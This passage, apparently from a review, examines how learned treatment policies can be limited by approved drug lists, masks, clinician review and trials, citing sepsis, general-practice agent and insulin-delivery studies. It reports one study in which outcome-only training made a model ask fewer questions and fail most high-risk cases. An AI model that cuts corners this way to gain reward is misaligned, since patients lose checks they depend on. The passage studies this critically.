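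Suppose the clinics set C to 1 for an unauthorised treatment and 0 for anything else, weight all decisions equally and allow a breach rate of 1%. Over 10,000 decisions, d is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the system can give 100 unauthorised treatments and still satisfy the formula. It also has an incentive to use the full allowance, since D's estimated 15-point advantage would bring roughly 15 more patients under control. None of the 100 patients would have agreed to D, and the committee would not have approved it for any of them.

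The formula also limits only the average over possible runs, so one run could contain no breaches and another 200. With γ = 0.99, a breach 100 decisions from now counts only 37% as much as one today. Many algorithms also turn the limit back into a penalty for each breach, and adjust the size of that penalty during training.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out several stricter versions. One requires that

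P[C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ] = 1 at every step t.

With ξ = 0, this rules out every unauthorised treatment, as a mask does. In theory, setting d = 0 in the averaged version has the same effect, because non-negative costs average zero only if they are all zero, but the two versions differ during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) warns that common methods satisfy average constraints only in the long run and may break them an unlimited number of times while learning. The clinics already know which drugs are approved, so the system does not need to learn this by giving patients unapproved ones.

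The same paper uses a running "budget" to track how close a system is to breaking a constraint. For the rule that allows two dose increases a month, the budget would start at 2 and fall by 1 with each increase. At 0, the mask would block further increases.

Limits on average harm are more suitable for harms that no treatment avoids entirely. For example, the committee might accept A, B and C if at most 5% of patients become dizzy. But Zhao cautions that such a limit may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that clinicians' authority and checks on individual actions may also be necessary. A limit that holds for the patients used in training can also fail for others, as Kwon and colleagues found for most of the algorithms they tested.

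### Staying close to recorded practice

Another group of methods keeps the policy close to what clinicians have done before. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Qin and colleagues use for their initial policy, selects only from treatments that clinicians chose often enough for similar patients. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the records.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that restricting treatments alone isn't enough, because a series of ordinary treatments can still lead to a patient condition that the records barely cover. They add a "guardian", a classifier that checks whether the data cover each combination of patient state and treatment. Training then limits how often the policy may leave the covered region. Because this too is a limit on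 an expected value, such departures become unlikely but remain possible.

Staying near the data reduces extrapolation errors, but these methods follow what doctors did, which can differ from what the committee approved. Suppose doctors give D to 10% of similar patients and C to 3%, and the method keeps any treatment given to at least 5% of them. It would keep D, which is unauthorised, and drop C, which is approved. The records may also contain unsafe treatments, so Yan and colleagues impose separate safety limits. Zhao treats an algorithm's conservatism as evidence about its statistical behaviour, not as "a certificate of clinical safety". In the clinics, such a method would work best for choosing among treatments already on the approved list. It could stop the system from choosing B for women over seventy while the records contain so few who have taken it.

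### Escalation when the system is uncertain

Qin and colleagues' system consults an expert when its five neural networks give sufficiently different estimates of a treatment's value. For each treatment, the software divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the size of their mean. It takes the highest result across treatments, compresses it to a score below 1 and consults an expert if the score is above 0.2. Suppose the highest result is for treatment B, with estimates of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The score is 0.13, so the system proceeds without consulting an expert. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is the same but the score is 0.36, so the system consults an expert.

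Agreement among the five networks doesn't show that they are right, because they all learn from the same records, and confounding in those records is likely to bias them all in the same way. In this design, uncertain cases collect in a buffer until there are enough for a batch, and the expert's answers become training data. This may improve later decisions, but it protects the current patient only if treatment is delayed until the expert answers.

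Staff can also change the threshold while the system is running. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would let the second example through without a question. The approved drugs would be the same, but the system would have more autonomy, so the committee should have to approve that change too.

Singh and colleagues add a separate check for unusual patients, because a system can be confident and wrong about a kind of patient it has never encountered. They also want people to set risk thresholds that send certain decisions to a clinician however confident the system is.

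### Three routes and the meaning of silence

The supervisory layer in Singh and colleagues' framework uses these checks to send each proposed action along one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | Example | If no clinician responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous execution | Operational step with low risk and high confidence, for a familiar kind of patient, within the rules on contact and consent | Sending a refill reminder | The action goes ahead without a request for review |
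| Clinician review with a default | Clinical action at or near the risk threshold, or moderate confidence | Standard increase in medication | The recommended action goes ahead after a set time |
| Clinician decision required | High risk, low confidence, an unusual patient or a decision reserved for people | Starting a new medication | Nothing happens |

Singh and colleagues expect decisions to receive less review as the system builds a track record. Their definition of autonomous execution covers only operational steps such as scheduling, yet they also expect the share of clinical actions performed autonomously to grow. They do not specify the conditions under which a decision may receive less review, and their simulation did not test the routing of decisions. In the blood-pressure clinics, taking switches from A to B off the route that requires a decision would remove a review that the committee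 demanded. This would be a new permission even if the list of drugs stayed the same.

The middle route is the hardest to reconcile with clinician approval because it relies on the doctor's silence. A silent doctor may have read the recommendation and agreed, or may be on holiday and not have seen it, and the software can't distinguish the two cases. Approval is a decision, and a doctor can't make it without seeing the recommendation, so silence alone doesn't amount to approval.

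An earlier decision can still authorise the action. The doctor approved dose changes within the set range at enrolment, so a later notice about raising the dose of A only gives the doctor a chance to object, and the increase can go ahead if nobody answers. The doctor gave no such approval for a switch from A to B, so switching without a reply would be a breach.

Suppose the system proposes 1,000 treatment switches, 50 of them harmful, and doctors would refuse all 50 if they saw them. If doctors don't open 20% of the messages in time, and harmful proposals are as likely as the others to go unread, 10 harmful switches take effect. More would take effect if doctors missed messages mainly on busy days, when patients are also sicker.

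The argument for letting a dose change go ahead when no clinician replies is that waiting also does harm. Doctors often fail to increase treatment when a patient's blood pressure stays high (therapeutic inertia), and Singh and colleagues designed their framework partly to counter this. If silence always blocks a change, a patient at 170/100 could stay on a low dose for months. The clinics can reduce that delay by passing an unanswered message to a second clinician after a day or two. They can also approve more dose changes in advance, which gives the system more freedom without treating silence as approval.

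Whatever the rule for unanswered recommendations, the log should record them separately from accepted ones. Suppose doctors accept 480 of 1,000 recommendations, refuse 120 and leave 400 unanswered. The agreement rate is 80% among the cases they answered, but 88% if the software counts unanswered recommendations as accepted. If the clinics then used the higher figure to justify less review, the system would gain autonomy partly because doctors had not responded.

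### From proposal to limited trial

The medical committee wrote the list, so it has the authority to add D. If adding D changes the software's intended use, the maker may also need the regulator's permission. The learning system should be able to propose D but not add it.

One reason is that a longer list never looks worse by the system's estimates, so those estimates could always be used to justify expansion, and they may be wrong. In Rhee's stroke study, a learned policy seemed to do better than physicians, but the advantage was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after adjusting for how ill patients were at the start. The records also don't show whether the clinics' nurses know how to monitor D or whether patients would accept it.

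In Singh and colleagues' framework, an action becomes available when the software estimates that it is likely enough to be carried out. This estimate depends partly on how willing clinicians are to act on the recommendation, so the list of available actions grows as willingness rises, without anyone deciding to extend it. This is a sensible way to avoid recommending things that won't happen, but an action that is likely to be carried out may still be unauthorised. The software must therefore choose only from available actions that are also on the committee's list.

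For D, the process would start with a report from the system, for example that D ranks first for adults under seventy with normal kidneys, based on the ten patients in the records who took it. Zhao proposes an "evidence ladder" for deciding whether a learned policy is fit for use, and its steps can be adapted to a single drug.

The committee would first ask whether blood pressure after two months is the right measure, or whether D's side effects matter as much. Analysts would then check whether doctors had given D mainly to mild cases, and whether the records cover the patients for whom the system would choose D. If the comparison seems fair, they would estimate D's benefit by more than one method, using records that were not used to choose D. They would then work out how large a hidden difference between the patients would have to be to explain the 15 points. A silent period could follow,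 in which the software records when it would have chosen D but nobody sees or acts on the result. This tests the data feeds and shows how many patients the change would affect, but it can't show whether D works better.

The committee could stop at any of these points. If it continues, its written decision would specify the doses, the eligible patients, the monitoring and a requirement that a clinician agree before any patient starts D. D would then enter the list only for patients who consent to a trial, and the entry would expire when the trial ends. Platform trials add new arms under a protocol in a similar way.

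The trial would assign patients to A or D at random, which removes the confounding. If the true control rates are 60% and 75%, about 150 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If D's real advantage is only 5 points, each group would need nearly 1,500. Ten patients from the clinics' records are far too few to detect either difference reliably.

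After the trial, the committee could add D for everyone who resembles the trial's patients, restrict it further or leave it out. If it added D, monitoring would continue and there would be a way to withdraw D quickly. Zhao recommends recording who is responsible for approval, what triggers a new evaluation and how to reverse a change.

### The cost of a tight list

The main objection to these designs is that they keep better treatments from patients. If D's 15-point advantage is real, keeping 1,000 patients on A leaves about 150 more of them with uncontrolled blood pressure. A study of masking outside medicine, *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), found that overly strict masks can prevent a system from learning the best policy. A mask that excludes D also prevents the system from gathering its own evidence about the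 drug.

But nobody yet knows whether D's advantage is real, and a mistake would harm patients. The list also restricts only the software. Doctors can still prescribe D, and the system could flag patients for whom D ranks first. This argument is weaker in clinics where the software manages most patients and doctors rarely see them, because the list then determines in practice which treatments patients receive.

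The committee can also avoid making the list stricter than necessary. Zhao wants the required evidence to depend partly on how reversible an action is, and accepts cautious learning during use for low-risk messages. The clinics could therefore let the system experiment with the timing of reminders while still requiring the full procedure for new drugs. They could also set a deadline for answering each proposal. If a committee takes a year to consider D, patients may go without a useful treatment for that year.

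## Studies on patient records and simulated patients

Analysts can use old records or simulated patients to estimate how well a policy that includes drug D would work before any patient receives the drug in a trial. Most research on learned treatment policies uses only these methods. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies in which software learned from fixed records. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two tested them in a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

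### Scoring a policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation takes records that doctors produced under one policy and estimates how the same kinds of patients would have fared under another. One method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …,

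with one factor for each decision. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that doctors gave it. The estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes.

Suppose doctors gave D to 10 of 1,000 similar patients, 8 of the 10 reached control, and the new policy would give D to all 1,000. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and everyone else gets 0, so the estimated control rate is 8 × 100/1,000 = 80%. The calculation uses 1,000 records, but its effective sample size is only 10, and one more failure among those 10 would lower the estimate by 10 points. If no doctor ever gave D, b is zero and there are no patients to weight.

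Few patients in the records receive every treatment a policy would choose over a long course, even when each treatment is common. A policy that chooses treatment every four hours for three days makes 18 decisions. If doctors have an even chance of agreeing with it each time, about one patient in 262,000 receives the policy's treatment throughout.

Other methods fit a model of what each treatment leads to. Fitted Q-evaluation uses nearly the same formula as the learning methods described earlier:

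Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of Q(s′, π(s′))).

The difference is that π(s′) is the treatment the policy under test would give next, instead of the one with the highest value. This method returns a number even for a treatment that no doctor gave to such a patient, and readers cannot tell from the number how much of it is extrapolation.

According to Zhao, importance sampling is unbiased if the records cover the policy's choices well, but its estimates can vary enormously. Estimates from a model vary less, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions for which the records offer little support. Agreement between the estimates wouldn't rule out confounding.

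### What a simulator can add

Software can try a treatment on simulated patients thousands of times without harming anyone. How much this reveals about a rare treatment depends on how the simulator generates the patients' responses. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which Frost and colleagues used, gives each virtual patient individual values for features such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. The FDA accepts it in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. To the extent that its physiology is accurate, it can show the effects of insulin doses that doctors rarely order. But it can't test a drug that nobody has built into it, and if programmers added D to a blood-pressure simulator, the results would only reproduce the effect they had assumed.

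A digital twin is a simulator that learns patients' responses from data, so it inherits the gaps in that data. The twin that Qin and colleagues built updates a patient's condition by the rule

sₜ₊₁ = clip(sₜ + 0.05 × tanh(f), 0, 1),

where f is a neural network's prediction from the patient's history and treatments. Every measurement runs from 0 to 1, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so nothing can change by more than 0.05 in one step. This keeps long simulations stable. It also means that no treatment can make a patient's blood pressure collapse within a single step, so a policy that risked this would not lose any points for it.

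Qin and colleagues trained the twin on 10,000 synthetic patient histories with five possible treatments, one of them a placebo. They tested the learning system on a stream of synthetic patients whose ages jumped by about 22 years after the first 1,000 steps. The system, which uses five value networks to estimate its uncertainty, consulted a simulated expert in 13% of steps, compared with 15% for a standard single-network method and 21% for conservative Q-learning.

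All the methods had a safety rate of 1.0 in that test, so the rate can't show which is safer. It is the share of steps in which the recommended treatment passed the system's own rule-based gate without a fallback or an expert override, so it doesn't measure hazards that the rules leave out. The lower rate of expert queries is a real difference between the methods, but it was shown only with synthetic patients and a synthetic expert.

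### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which a team at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the right doses are often hard to judge. The software learned from intensive-care records to choose among 25 actions covering the two treatments. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The title of the paper by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues says that the system "learns optimal treatment strategies", although the evidence was retrospective.

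"Optimal" was a strong word to use about sepsis treatment, which doctors still dispute. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, calls the system a proof of concept and adds that a single blood-pressure target no longer seems appropriate in sepsis and that the right balance of fluids and vasopressors remains under debate. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that learned sepsis policies face a "severe evaluation challenge" because sepsis is poorly understood.

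Some of the original team later examined the system's safety. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* presents this project as a step towards general regulatory requirements. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, which were giving too little or too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians had made the unsafe decision when each situation arose. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

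| Situation | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

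Clinicians made an unsafe decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions, about 7% fewer. It did better than clinicians on three hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the clinicians. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill in other respects, and their clinicians may have tolerated it deliberately. Some patients in the data were near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure, as some people do after bleeding around the brain. In such cases the clinician knew something missing from the records, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some "unsafe" decisions were probably intentional.

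Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The new version recommended unsafe treatment 18,929 times, 12% less often than clinicians and 6% less often than the original. It also suggested low doses of vasopressors more often, perhaps to correct untreated low blood pressure. Its value, estimated by off-policy evaluation, was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the safety rules reduced performance only slightly.

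That conclusion depends on the same kind of score that made the original system look so good. Festor and colleagues did not compare patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, because off-policy evaluation is unreliable for this. The counts are therefore fairly solid evidence of what the software would recommend in four situations, but they don't show that following those recommendations would save lives. Festor and colleagues also list hazards they did not cover, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure.

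### When the records reverse cause and effect

The AI Clinician learned from records that its designers had divided into four-hour blocks, and much of the later sepsis research did the same. Software learns more easily from regular time steps, but Frost and colleagues found that the blocks can seriously distort what happened. Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 13:00 and raises the patient's insulin at 13:14. Analysts usually pair each block's treatment with the previous block's measurements, to avoid using information recorded after a decision. This pairs the insulin increase with the normal readings from 08:00 to 12:00 and counts the high reading at 13:00 as part of what happened next. In the resulting data, the extra insulin appears to have raised the patient's glucose.

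Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Dividing the records into time blocks reversed the apparent order of the glucose reading and the insulin change in more than 70% of the cases where a high or low reading had prompted the change. The typical delay between a high reading and the response was only 14 minutes, so both often fell in the same block even when blocks were one hour long.

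The researchers then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator. A trained software agent acted as a competent but imperfect doctor and adjusted insulin at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. Three algorithms learned from its decisions, either with the original timing or after resampling into time blocks, and then treated virtual patients not used in training. With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the doctor clearly did so. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than they did with the original timing.

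Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem because it had learned the same false pattern as the policies. With the resampled blocks, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies then achieved, whereas with the original timing its predictions were reasonably accurate. Testing on new patients doesn't help if analysts divide those patients' records in the same way.

The trial shows that a policy can score well above current practice and still be worse for patients. If the blood-pressure clinics had only such a score in favour of D, they would not know whether D was better or worse for patients than current practice. The trial may exaggerate the effect, because the simulated doctor's decisions came at random times, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. It also doesn't show that the AI Clinician would have failed, since that system treats a different disease.

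### What must follow a good score

Zhao's "evidence ladder" of September 2026 addresses this gap with six rungs. Each higher rung depends on the ones below it and does not replace them. The AI Clinician is well known but far from the top rung.

| Rung | Question | The AI Clinician by 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulation | Does the problem given to the software match the clinical decision? | A reward for survival at 90 days; doctors still disputed the treatment targets |
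| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Partly: they did not contain all the reasons for treatment |
| Estimation | Does the policy score better than current practice? | Yes, by off-policy evaluation |
| Stress testing | Does it survive plausible changes and failures? | Festor and colleagues tested four hazards |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual care? | Not shown by the retrospective studies |
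| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Did not arise |

Zhao argues that a retrospective score is an early result and should not count as a clinical improvement. It does not measure whether clinicians follow the advice, how many alerts they can handle or what goes wrong during installation. A new policy also changes the conditions patients end up in. If the blood-pressure system raised doses faster than doctors do, it would soon have more patients on high doses than the records contain, and its estimates would be least reliable for them. Zhao therefore treats the difference between a policy and past practice as a sign of how much of the policy is untested.

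Zhao recommends three steps between simulation and a controlled study, as far as the risk permits: validation at other sites, a silent period and limited decision support. Monitoring after launch should cover the treatments the system chooses, clinicians' overrides and results in subgroups. Researchers should also publish an "evidence card" for each study, naming the highest level of evidence it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation.

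The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature, and nobody has shown that following it leads to better systems. On this ladder, a treatment that clinicians never gave fails at the second rung because the records contain no comparison, and a more sophisticated estimate at the third rung can't make up for that. The case for trying it has to come from other evidence, such as trials of the drug in other patients.

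### Limits that a system has to learn

Simulated tests can better show whether a system keeps to its limits, because researchers can construct cases where the right answer is to stop, ask or refer. In Murphy and Saenz's medication-refill task, a model first learned from examples of careful questioning. When further training rewarded only the final decision, the average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but questions per case fell from 2.8 to 1.3 and the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, and this was a single training run, so the size of the drop on those cases is uncertain.

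Rewarding informative questions helped only when the reward was the right size. In the dose-adjustment task, an ideal policy would ask roughly 2.8 questions per case. The model asked 1.2 when the reward for information had a weight of 0.03 and 4.1 when the weight was 0.2. How carefully such a system checks a patient can therefore depend on a setting that developers have to tune for each task.

Murphy and Saenz also removed every high-risk case from the examples for the diagnostic task. The resulting model never chose emergency treatment, so further training could never reward that choice. This is the reverse of the problem with D. A system can fail to use an approved, necessary treatment because its training data contained no examples of its use.

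In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the work of a general practitioner. They built 2,428 cases from real consultations, which two senior physicians had checked, and used another model to play the patient. The model under test could ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. An action mask prevented it from treating anyone before making a diagnosis. In 201 of the 485 test cases, the patient needed a referral. Treating one of these patients locally is much like breaching the approved set, because the patient is outside the group that the agent should manage.

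None of the 16 models, all available by mid-2026, did well with both the patients who needed a referral and those who didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70%, but missed 67% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40%, largely because it referred so many patients, including 72% of those who didn't need it. Greater medical knowledge did not reliably make a model better at identifying which patients to refer, although newer models may do better.

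Chen and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with explicit constraints on safety failures and the cost of tests.

| Version of the model | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Trained on reward alone | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Trained with constraints | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained training reduced missed referrals from about 180 to 165 and added about 14 unnecessary ones. Training without the constraints reduced missed referrals to about 168, so most of the reduction came from the training itself, and the remaining difference of three cases could easily be chance. The constraints were only penalties of adjustable size, and the researchers capped the safety penalty to keep training stable. They do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

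The 30-point penalty on the AI Clinician was a similar method and also had a modest effect. Because all four hazards depend on recorded measurements and doses, a hard constraint such as a mask could have blocked all 18,929 remaining recommendations and sent those patients to a clinician, who would know whether someone needed the unusual dose.

Masking is harder to apply to referral, because the model has to work out who needs it. In one case, a patient had blood in the stool, and examination found an irregular mass in the rectum. The untrained model diagnosed rectal cancer and tried to treat it locally, while the model trained with constraints referred the patient urgently. A designer could make referral compulsory whenever an examination finds such a mass, preventing the software from treating the patient itself. But this would work only for warning signs the designer had thought to list,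 and only if the model had carried out the examination.

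## Trials in which algorithms adjusted patients' treatment

Thousands of people with diabetes wear devices that deliver insulin to lower their blood glucose. Software changes the dose many times a day without anyone approving each change. This technology, called automated insulin delivery, is the most established example of autonomous action in treatment. Researchers developed it mainly for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, and have more recently tested it in type 2.

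### Automated insulin delivery

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading to a controller in the pump or on a phone. The controller predicts upcoming glucose levels and adjusts the pump's insulin flow. Later readings show the effect, and the controller adjusts the flow again.

Control-IQ, made by Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it increases the background flow of insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour. For example, if the prediction is 210 and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50, a full correction to 110 would take (210 − 110)/50 = 2 units. The system gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units, and less if insulin from an earlier dose is still active.

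The patient and clinician approve the dosing in advance by setting the figures used to calculate it, including the normal background rate of insulin and the effect of one unit. Most systems are "hybrid", so the patient must still enter meals and request the insulin for them. Some also adapt their own settings. The MiniMed 670G, for example, recalculates its settings from the patient's insulin use over recent days. These adjustments do not change the rules for other patients.

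The pump contains only insulin, so the controller can't give any other drug, whatever it calculates. But this doesn't limit the dose, and too much insulin can kill, so the dose needs its own limits.

If the sensor fails, the controller has no readings to act on, so systems typically alert the user and, after a short wait, return to the background rate programmed into the pump. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a less aggressive version of an earlier algorithm in 36 adults. The automation ran 90.2% of the time, so it was off for more than two hours a day on average. Participants' glucose still stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (time in range) 69% of the time, compared with 61% when they used a pump and sensor without automation.

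*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports a trial with 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in a narrower target range, about 100 to 180 mg/dL, for 52.8% of the time with automated delivery and 37.7% with standard insulin treatment. One patient had a severe episode of low glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. The fallback can be more dangerous than the automated mode, so a committee authorising such a system has to approve what happens when the software stops as well as what it does when it works.

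The pivotal trial of Control-IQ followed 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the system, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Because the control group also had pumps and sensors, the difference is good evidence that the automation itself helped. Time with low glucose also fell, and every participant completed the trial.

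Researchers then tested Control-IQ separately in younger patients, with one trial of 101 children aged 6 to 13 and another of 102 children under six. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that time in range for the children under six improved by 12.4 percentage points more than for those on standard care. Although the drug and the type of device were the same, the researchers did not assume that adults' results would hold for young children. The blood-pressure clinics could extend their approved set to new groups of patients in the same way.

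*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a larger trial of 252 people at 32 centres. The trial divided participants by their starting HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Among people who started above 8%, HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points more with automation than with injections. Among the others, automation reduced the time spent below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points more than injections did. The automated group switched from injections to a pump and also gained an algorithm, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes.

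*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials totalling 786 adults. Automated delivery increased time in the target glucose range by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five hours a day. The benefit looks large and consistent, but the trials averaged fewer than 80 participants, too few to reveal much about rare harms. Even if none of the 436 people who received automated delivery had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

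Machine learning can also copy a controller that engineers wrote. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, review seven randomised trials. One tested a neural network trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of an existing controller's decisions. Given the same inputs, the network and the controller differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, and patients had almost the same time in range with both during 20-hour sessions in a hotel. A learned policy can therefore stay very close to one that people have already approved. A small average difference doesn't rule out rare large ones, so the network would still need an external limit on the dose.

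### Learned dosing advice and who approved it

In hospital, insulin often comes by injection, and doctors revise the doses each day. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system called RL-DITR to recommend these doses. It learned from the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose. The other part, the policy, learned partly by trying doses on that simulated patient. Its training minimised

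L = L₁ + ε₁L₂ + ε₂L₃.

L₁ pushes the policy towards recorded doses that were followed by good glucose readings, and L₂ does the same for doses tried on the simulated patient. L₃ grows as the policy's doses move away from those doctors gave. The weights ε₁ and ε₂ set the balance between these terms. Any reading below 70 mg/dL was given the lowest possible reward. The policy could depart from doctors' habits if the expected gain was large enough, but could only recommend doses of 1 to 40 units of insulin.

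The trial enrolled 16 inpatients, who received doses based on the system's advice for up to five days. A physician confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, and the patients' other diabetes drugs stayed the same. Average glucose fell from about 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last. The trial had no control group, and the patients were eating standard meals and were in hospital to have their glucose lowered. The fall of 45 mg/dL was also about what Wang and colleagues had assumed clinicians would achieve when calculating the sample size. The trial is evidence that the system could work on a ward, but not that the system improved on ordinary care.

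Several of the same researchers also ran a controlled trial, which began before the 16-patient trial but was published later. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three centres in China to insulin doses recommended by software or chosen by senior diabetes doctors. Over five days, time in range averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the doctors. The adjusted difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided beforehand that the software would count as "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. Because the interval included zero, the result doesn't establish that the software was better.

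In this trial, endocrinologists chose each patient's insulin regimen, for example one long-acting dose a day or several doses around meals, and the software calculated the amounts. Physicians reviewed its recommendations on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760. The trial therefore tested the software together with doctors who could refuse its advice. The eight refusals could matter, because a single large overdose of insulin can be fatal and nobody knows what those recommendations would have done. The trial excluded pregnant patients and people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, so its results don't support using the software for them.

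A voice assistant had more control over individual doses, but its rules were fixed. In a trial by Nayak and colleagues, which Rodrigues and colleagues describe, people with type 2 diabetes reported their morning glucose at home to an Amazon Alexa device. It used guideline-based rules that clinicians had approved to tell them how to change their once-daily insulin. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days under standard care. The assistant made 7.3 dose changes per patient over eight weeks, compared with 1.6 under standard care.

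This trial most closely matches what the blood-pressure clinics allow, because doctors there also approve dose changes in advance. It was small and relied on patient-reported readings. Still, the frequent adjustments probably account for most of the gain, and they required no learned policy. Clinics that want to avoid delays in raising doses could start with fixed rules and get much of the benefit without the risks of a system that learns.

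The benefit has been less clear when patients approve each dose. The PEPPER system suggests mealtime insulin doses by comparing the meal with similar past ones. Participants accepted a median of 87% of its suggestions, and built-in safety limits restricted a median of 5%. Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with a standard calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial ended early because the maker discontinued a device. Another adaptive calculator, ABC4D, did no better than a non-adaptive one. Patients accepted only 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the standard calculator's, so the result partly reflects how much they trusted it.

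*Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* was a pilot study of CURATE.AI, which fits a separate model to each patient and needs three data points that link a dose to a response. Physicians made the dosing decisions. Of 18 people recruited, only three reached the phase with AI recommendations, mainly because the others had not needed enough dose changes to calibrate the software. A patient who does well on one dose provides no information about other doses. Changing that dose just to calibrate the model would be exploration, and a doctor would have little reason to approve it when the current treatment works.

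### A bandit that learned during the trial

The Oralytics trial let an algorithm explore, but only with reminders to brush teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Participants used an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. If so, another program picked the message at random from an existing collection. The learning algorithm could not write messages, so it could not use free text to give other advice.

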